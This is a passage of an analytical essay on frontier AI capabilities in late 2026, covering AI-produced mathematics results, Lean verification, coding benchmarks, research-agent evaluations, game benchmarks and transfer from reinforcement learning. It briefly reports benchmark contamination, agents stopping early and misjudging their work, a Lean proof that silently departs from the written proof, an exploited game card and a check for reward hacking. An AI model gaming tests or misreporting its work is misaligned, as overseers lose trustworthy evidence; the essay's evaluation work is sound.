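### The ten results of August 2026

Open problems allow a comparison with the best humans. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists results in fields from geometry to quantum computing. One gives new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Another proves the existence of "non-sofic" groups, algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. Others settle problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. OpenAI says finding the solutions took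 tokens worth about $2,000 at the prices of its existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People then used Astra to help write the papers, and Astra produced formal proofs that a computer could check.

Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

On each of these problems, Astra did something no human had managed. That alone doesn't make it superhuman, because any mathematician who proves a new theorem does the same. The breadth of the list is more unusual, since few mathematicians could contribute to so many fields.

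The list also leaves out failed attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. Mowshowitz points out that a fair estimate of what the ten results cost would include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao. Because companies announce only their successes, outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

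### What a Lean proof certifies

No journal had reviewed the ten results when OpenAI published them. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that the announcement carried weight because of its formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem, its definitions and every step of the proof as code. A program called the kernel then passes or fails the proof by checking that each step follows logically from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

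Lean makes proving a theorem a checkable task, but writing the Lean proof can take enormous effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had added to Lean's library.

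Passing the check means the formal statement is true. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem, because a mistake in one definition can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one. She also has to judge whether the result matters.

The check also doesn't cover the written proof that mathematicians read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof of this fact that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0, that product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code passes even though the written proof is wrong.

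They found similar mismatches in a far more important result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. One bound in the written paper requires four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean bound requires five and is therefore weaker. Another Lean bound differs from the one in the paper and has a different proof.

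Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

In October OpenAI announced a rigorous construction of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This would settle the first half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists, who checked that the Lean code matched the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't released.

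### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problems the model fails on.

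Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports disagree about who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

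Only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but mathematicians will need much longer to check the rest. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without formal proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

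The writing is also uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

Even if a quarter of the 372 families turned out to be wrong, 279 would remain. No human mathematician could produce that many new results in so many fields in a few months. But mathematicians need to understand a result before they can build on it, and a Lean proof doesn't provide that understanding.

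### A test that counts the failures

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős tests models on open problems under fixed conditions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

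A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Question | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can n numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
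| 74 | Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable still need infinitely many colours? | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 describe the growth of some network problem? | 1 of 3 | $617 |

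Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of numbers in which every subset adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can be smaller than the largest in a set of the same number of powers of two, starting from 1, by at most a fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing that the factor can be as large as desired if the set is large enough.

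Astra never solved any of the other 63 problems. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of them. If the average chance of success had been even 2% per attempt, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its ability on this set was very uneven. The results may understate its mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean code.

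Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. OpenAI didn't work under Epoch's budget, so these solutions don't change Astra's score. But they show that AI can now solve a substantial share of problems that specialists had failed to solve, although most of the set remains open. Models are better than the best humans on some problems, but a mathematician can't yet pick any open problem and rely on a model to solve it.

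Bloom and Adamczewski also stress that the test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem) he needs than to prove them. A model that solved all 68 problems could still be poor at deciding what to prove next.

### Speed and cost

The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 per solution, including the cost of failures. That is much less than a mathematician's annual salary, and specialists had worked on many of these problems for decades. OpenAI says the average result in the October manuscripts took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot.

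The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that it took 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, which Mowshowitz estimates would have cost a customer about $22 million. If a mathematician costs $200,000 a year to employ, that would pay for about 110 years of work. OpenAI presumably paid less than the retail price. The speed is clearly superhuman, but whether AI was cheaper depends on how many years human mathematicians would have needed.

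OpenAI's system may also have had help. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The Yang–Mills proof openly builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, AI supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour, using an approach that a human had already found. Witten knows of no such approach to the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

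### Coding

The evidence on coding is harder to interpret because a program can pass its tests and still be a poor product. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

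METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them, and METR's current set has too few. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even an accurate figure wouldn't establish that a model was superhuman, because an especially good programmer would complete more than half of her two-day assignments.

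Faulty tests also distort coding scores. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software problems, and tests check the results. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark has this fault. Even an excellent programmer could lose many points on these problems. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, which can raise their scores without any gain in skill.

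Models still fail often on messier jobs. Vellum reports that Astra completed 63.9% of a set of database migration tasks, which require moving stored data from one system to another. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 42.7%. That is a large improvement, but a professional who left more than a third of such jobs unfinished would need close supervision.

Studies of working developers measure what people produce with AI's help. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes, reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

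The figures for coding activity and releases could both be right. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The other 64% takes as long as before, so the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The rest of the work might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding out what users need. The real split is unknown, and some of the extra code may be of little use. Either way, AI can write code much faster than a typical programmer without speeding up software development nearly as much.

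### What produced the gains?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. RLVR plausibly caused much of the progress, since mathematics and code have the best verifiers. The clearest measurement of its effect is still DeepSeek's 62-point rise on the AIME from reinforcement learning alone. No comparable before-and-after test separates the effect of RLVR from that of pretraining in Astra.

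All five models in Epoch's test had the same budget, tools and surrounding software, so Astra's lead over the older models probably comes from differences in the models themselves. Astra solved two problems and the older models solved none. This gap is small, but it is unlikely to be luck because Astra solved both problems on every further attempt. Its advantage could come from better pretraining, more RLVR or both.

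The computing power a model uses to answer also matters. Four of Astra's successes on the Erdős problems cost more than the $300 limit. The Navier–Stokes run used far more computation than the average October result, and Brown said that OpenAI could use much more still.

The software around the model has mixed effects. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a system for delegating work to copies of themselves, along with 476,000 mathematics papers. In earlier tests on other open conjectures, neither addition had improved accuracy over a basic setup. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working notes.

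Some of the apparent jump also came from people asking better questions. Mowshowitz cites reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable could also prove the existence of non-sofic groups once someone asked them to. Those models evidently had an ability nobody had used, so a breakthrough can come after a model first becomes capable of it.

Even someone with full access to Astra's training couldn't assign RLVR one fixed share of the credit, because the causes reinforce one another. Suppose a base model solves 1% of a set of problems, and RLVR alone raises that to 5%, extra computing power alone to 2%, and both together to 20%. RLVR then adds 4 percentage points without the extra computing power and 18 with it. Such an interaction is likely in practice, because RLVR teaches models to produce the long chains of thought that use the extra computing power.

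## Do models lag at strategy, judgement and other work that is hard to check?

Most benchmarks leave out open-ended work because no program can grade it. Epoch AI describes the classic benchmark as a set of short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and harder for models than for human experts. Models have now saturated many of these tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Relaxing any of these requirements makes a test slower and more expensive to create, so the evidence on strategy and judgement comes mostly from a few small studies.

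### Grading without a verifier

When work can't be checked automatically, experts usually judge it instead, but they often disagree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance is even weaker evidence of quality if a developer can generate many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

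Researchers can also test a smaller judgement. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model shown competing proposals for AI safety research picks the one that experienced safety researchers prefer. The test has 92 comparisons and is quick to score. But it measures agreement with the experts, so it couldn't show that a model has better taste than they do.

*TastyBench* uses the speed at which a paper collects citations instead of expert judgement. Frontier models were bad at predicting it. But the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of whether a project was worth doing, and a good researcher might predict them badly too.

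Long games are another way around the problem, because they have a clear score but leave the player to work out how to earn it. Results from real work, such as money raised or research finished, avoid artificial tasks, but the companies selling the models often hold the data.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a "shadow evaluation". They give an AI agent (a language model running in software that lets it use a computer) the main question of a good research paper. The paper isn't public yet, so the agent can't have memorized the findings and can't look them up. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the same question, then review what the agent writes.

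The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, which they call Personas, is about the characters a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. It requires a detector for when new data have drifted from the old.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with software called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, an additional computing budget, and full access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment, delegate work to subagents, and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

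The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 colleagues who had predicted the outcome, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own first ideas.

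They nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the logs, including poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

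The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became less interesting each time it discarded one.

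In a third, closely related failure, neither agent started over. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent the rest of the run on a paper about why nothing worked. Both could have given the question to a subagent that had no information about the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way.

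The last two failures were using resources poorly and losing track of instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used the paid review it had been told to get.

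Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them.

### How much the rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers were also not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had each already answered the same question in their own way. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, made many of the same criticisms, and at least one fault, exceeding the page limit, is hard to attribute to bias.

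The software is a more serious worry, because the OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and they lost some accumulated context with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, Codex. That agent did better at finding a dataset with real drift, but it still ran experiments too small to settle anything and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

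Better elicitation (getting a model to show the ability it has) helped somewhat. In pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers. But when the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software after those pilots, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the basic problems remained.

The team's own expectations could also have affected the design. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) acknowledges that two of the team's leaders are known for their position in the debate over self-improving AI, and that some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and the group never agreed on what the failures were. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had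 become stuck on an early belief.

The study also had no human control group given the same question, six days and budget. The original authors had taken far longer and used far more computing power. The rejected papers fell short of a conference standard that a good researcher might also miss in six days. However, lack of time can't explain why an agent with an unsatisfactory paper stopped early with more than half its money left.

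### Research with a score to aim for

If the agents failed only because research has no verifier, they should do much better when their work is scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's InnovationEval, a scored test in which agents try to invent a machine learning technique that matches the improvement from a recent paper they have never seen. The first technique they try to match is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

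The best AI-designed technique raised the model's score by 15% as much as SDPO did. The agents had a score to improve and still fell far short, so the lack of a score can't be the whole explanation.

However, the comparison is harsh on the agents, because Owen and Bye chose a technique that had worked and left out human teams whose ideas failed. A typical research group with the same budget might also get results well below SDPO's. The comparison also covers only one technique, and the agents might do better or worse on another.

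*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a very different result. Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and he tests the last two. A model is given a fixed problem in AI research and chooses which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports the results, so a model can't score higher by being better at programming. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

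Sherburn measures taste by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the taste. He recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard by a factor of 2.3, which means it would need about 17 chip-hours to match a result that took the expert 40. It did so at about a thirtieth of the cost.

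The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might need anywhere from 9 to 35 chip-hours for the same result. Even at the low end, the model is slightly ahead of a demanding baseline, the best of at least two experts on each task.

TasteVal is strong evidence that models can judge which experiment to run next, as well as do the engineering of research. It doesn't contradict the shadow evaluations outright, because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and the model can see from its score whether it is making progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and that is where they went wrong. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, and Sherburn finds that the best models' advantage has been growing quickly, so some of the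 difference may be due to a few months of progress.

InnovationEval's results are harder to reconcile with TasteVal's, since both benchmarks provide a score. The results may differ because InnovationEval requires a new idea, while a well-chosen series of ordinary experiments can solve a TasteVal task. If so, models are now very good at searching among known options but still weak at inventing new ones. The two benchmarks have only nine tasks between them, too few to establish this.

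### Learning a game by playing it

The head of a laboratory gets better at her job partly by doing it, and Epoch's EBR-bench tests whether models also improve with practice. It has them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which the player builds a deck, explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section that Epoch uses. The model can take notes between games, and only its last few games count.

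The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an experienced player's score of 20 objectives. The models' main tactical weakness was handling a penalty called fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day sooner. A day lasts about 15 rounds for an expert and about 5 with random play. It lasted fewer than 8 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

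They also explored too little. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, and most of the games were free practice, but the models kept returning to the same few decks. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models. Giving the models an experienced player's advice added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, so they had trouble applying good lessons as well as discovering them. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.

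That finding no longer holds for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a run of ten playthroughs with a run of two, which gives the model no chance to practise. In July, models did no better in the longer run, or did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch now finds that GPT-6 Astra scores above the median human on average and occasionally matches the best human.

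For the human comparison, the benchmark's creators recruited 13 people with varying experience of games through their own networks. The players used nearly the same text interface as the models for up to 60 hours, and the best of them reached all 21 objectives.

Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen at Epoch AI found that Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip many of the tactics the test was meant to measure, so Astra's official score comes from games without it. Earlier models had used the card without finding this exploit, but the best human player had found it. Finding it is a real strategic discovery, but it is little evidence of how well the model plays otherwise.

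The software also caused part of the early failure. When a game's record grows too long, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by almost as much. So a setting unrelated to the game can affect scores as much as practice did for most models. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch in July, concluded that the test might measure learning but gave models poor conditions for showing it. Epoch accepted much of this criticism but kept most of the set-up because it wants to measure how well models organize their own notes.

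Models have made similar progress in other games. Slay the Spire is a computer card game in which the cards and enemies change each time. According to Ou and Simon Chen at Epoch, frontier models could barely beat it a few months ago, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution to the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzles.

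Kirgis and colleagues cited the flat scores in Earthborne Rangers to support their conclusion that models don't learn from failure. That support is now much weaker. Their observations of research agents still hold, but the models that wrote the rejected papers were the same as, or closely related to, the ones that failed to improve at the game. Newer models may do better at both the game and research.

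### AI research inside the companies

Tests with a fixed task leave out most of what a research organization does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list the rest. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. The paper divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run or deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. It breaks down the work that needs taste in particular detail, because people disagree most about that work.

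The researchers then rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are the researchers' own impressions, which they call quite subjective.

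In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. That description fits level 3 or 4 on this scale. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

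That figure is ambiguous because an intervention could be a brief clarification or the idea that rescued the project. Either way, a success rate for these tasks partly measures the supervisors' contribution. The definition also leaves out choosing what to study, so even a perfect intern of this kind would provide little evidence about that skill.

Averages over tasks can also mislead. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the slowest part of research will limit its overall speed, much as faster coding alone does little to speed up software releases. They leave open whether faster AI progress requires open-ended work, since companies might make a lot of progress by improving what they can measure.

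### Persuading people

Strategy also involves dealing with people who have their own aims, and models seem to be better than skilled humans at one important part of this, persuasion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

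This tested more than fluent writing, because the people who donated gave up something they valued. If persuasion is a soft skill that is hard to check automatically, this is a serious counterexample to the idea that models lag at all such skills.

Persuasion is easier to measure than most strategic work, though, because donations can be counted and arrive quickly. A negotiator who also has to keep a partner's trust for ten years, or guess how a rival will respond to a price cut, gets slower and less clear feedback. Success with donors doesn't show how well a model would do at that kind of work. The game results don't show it either, because Epoch's setup of Earthborne Rangers has one player and no human opponent.

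### Which parts of strategic skill lag?

The evidence on strategy is too uneven to support a single conclusion. The table assesses each of the five parts of the laboratory head's job separately. Where models lag, the last column gives a judgement about the most likely cause.

| Part of strategic skill | Is there a lag? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Unclear: the main research tests supplied the problem | Unknown |
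| Planning under uncertainty | Shown in open-ended research, absent in TasteVal's scored experiments | Partly missing ability, partly elicitation |
| Dealing with other agents | Absent in persuasion, unclear against rivals | Unknown, if there is a lag |
| Learning from experience | Shown in mid-2026, much smaller by October | Missing ability, made worse by the software |
| Recognizing failure and changing course | Shown, but in very few projects | Mostly missing ability |

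The last row is the most likely to be a real weakness. The research agents had the money, time and fresh subagents they needed to start again, and reviewers kept rejecting their work. Two models in two different software systems still failed to do it. Better software might force a restart after several bad reviews, but somebody would still need the skill in question, which is judging whether a bad review means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small.

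The evidence on planning is more mixed. Stopping early looks partly like a habit that prompting can correct. Kirgis and colleagues note that on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, GPT-5.5 needed a prompt to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. They suspect that models' estimates of how much work fits into an hour come from human writing and are too low for what the models can do. If so, a model may plan well once someone corrects those estimates. Dropping a good hypothesis after one tiny experiment is a different kind of mistake, and the agents made it even after the team had added instructions to explore for longer.

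To test convincingly how well a model chooses research problems, evaluators would have to let the model and human researchers pick their own questions, then compare whether the answers turned out to matter. This could take years.

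## How much does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Researchers call it transfer when skill learned on tasks with a verifier carries over to tasks without one. An example would be a model getting better at choosing research problems because it practiced mathematics and programming.

Whether the gap can last depends heavily on how much skill transfers from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. Suppose a training run raises a model's level at checkable tasks by 10 points, on a scale that compares both kinds of work with skilled humans. If nothing transfers, the gap grows by 10 points. If open-ended work improves by 4 points, the model is better at both, but the gap still grows by 6. RLVR alone would widen the gap unless the whole gain transferred. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a model worse at another.

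### Released models and single-subject training

Researchers measure transfer in two ways. One is to compare a released model with the base model its developer started from, on subjects that the later training covered and subjects it didn't. This method covers models people use, but developers mix different data and methods, so it is hard to tell what caused a change. The other is to train several copies of one model, each on a single subject, and test every copy on all the subjects. This isolates the effect of the training data, but it is expensive, so researchers usually use small models and short runs.

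Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Breaking Barriers*. They tested 18 released models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, medicine and finance. On average, reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the subjects a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points on the others.

Four of the 18 models largely determine the second average. Their scores outside their training subjects changed by more than 20 points, and without them the average change is −0.3 points. One coding recipe lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score on other subjects by 23 points but raised a 14-billion-weight model's by 24. The results from the released models are therefore better evidence that transfer is unreliable than that it is usually harmful.

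For the controlled test, Hu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, one on programming problems and one on knowledge questions, using 40,000 for each. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics. Outside mathematics it lost 1.8 points overall, because it got worse at the knowledge tests even though it improved at programming. The gap between its gains inside and outside mathematics grew during training and then levelled off.

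Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that mathematics and code share a structured style of reasoning, while legal questions require interpretation and judgement. A simpler possibility is that such a small model doesn't know enough law or medicine, and practice at algebra can't supply the missing facts. Hu and colleagues also scored every benchmark by accuracy, so their results are about transfer between subjects with checkable answers.

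### Six subjects compared

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-weight base model, each on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects. The table shows how many points they reported that each kind of training added. "Simulation" means working out what a program will output without running it, and "tables" means answering questions about data in tables.

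| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
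| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

No kind of training lowered any average score. But mathematics training raised scores by 17.0 points in mathematics and by only 2.7 on average in the other five subjects. Scores on logic puzzles and tables hardly improved unless the training included those tasks.

Mathematics scores, by contrast, improved after any kind of training. Cheng and colleagues think this is because base models are pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out skill that is already there. They cite a finding by Rulin Shao and others that even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score. A higher mathematics score after training on something else is therefore weak evidence that a new skill has transferred.

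It is unclear which group strategic skill belongs to. Pretraining data include many books about business, war and politics, so a model may have strategic knowledge that training on other tasks could bring out. But people rarely write down the options they rejected or why they changed course, so a model may be as unprepared for those parts of the job as it is for logic puzzles.

The bottom row shows that a model trained on all six checkable subjects did about as well in each as a model that had specialized in it. A lab with verifiers for many subjects can therefore train on all of them instead of relying on transfer, but it can't do this for open-ended work.

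### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one using GRPO with a verifier and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

Both copies improved from 13.0% to over 50% on the 2024 AIME, but their results on other tasks differed. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming and barely changed on following precise instructions (69.2% to 70.0%). The copy trained by imitation fell to 21.9% on programming and 42.3% on following instructions.

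Huan and colleagues also propose a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from one test of conversational question answering, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, the index is about 5%. So reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly preserved the model's other abilities and improved them only slightly.

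### Training on mathematics or on conversation

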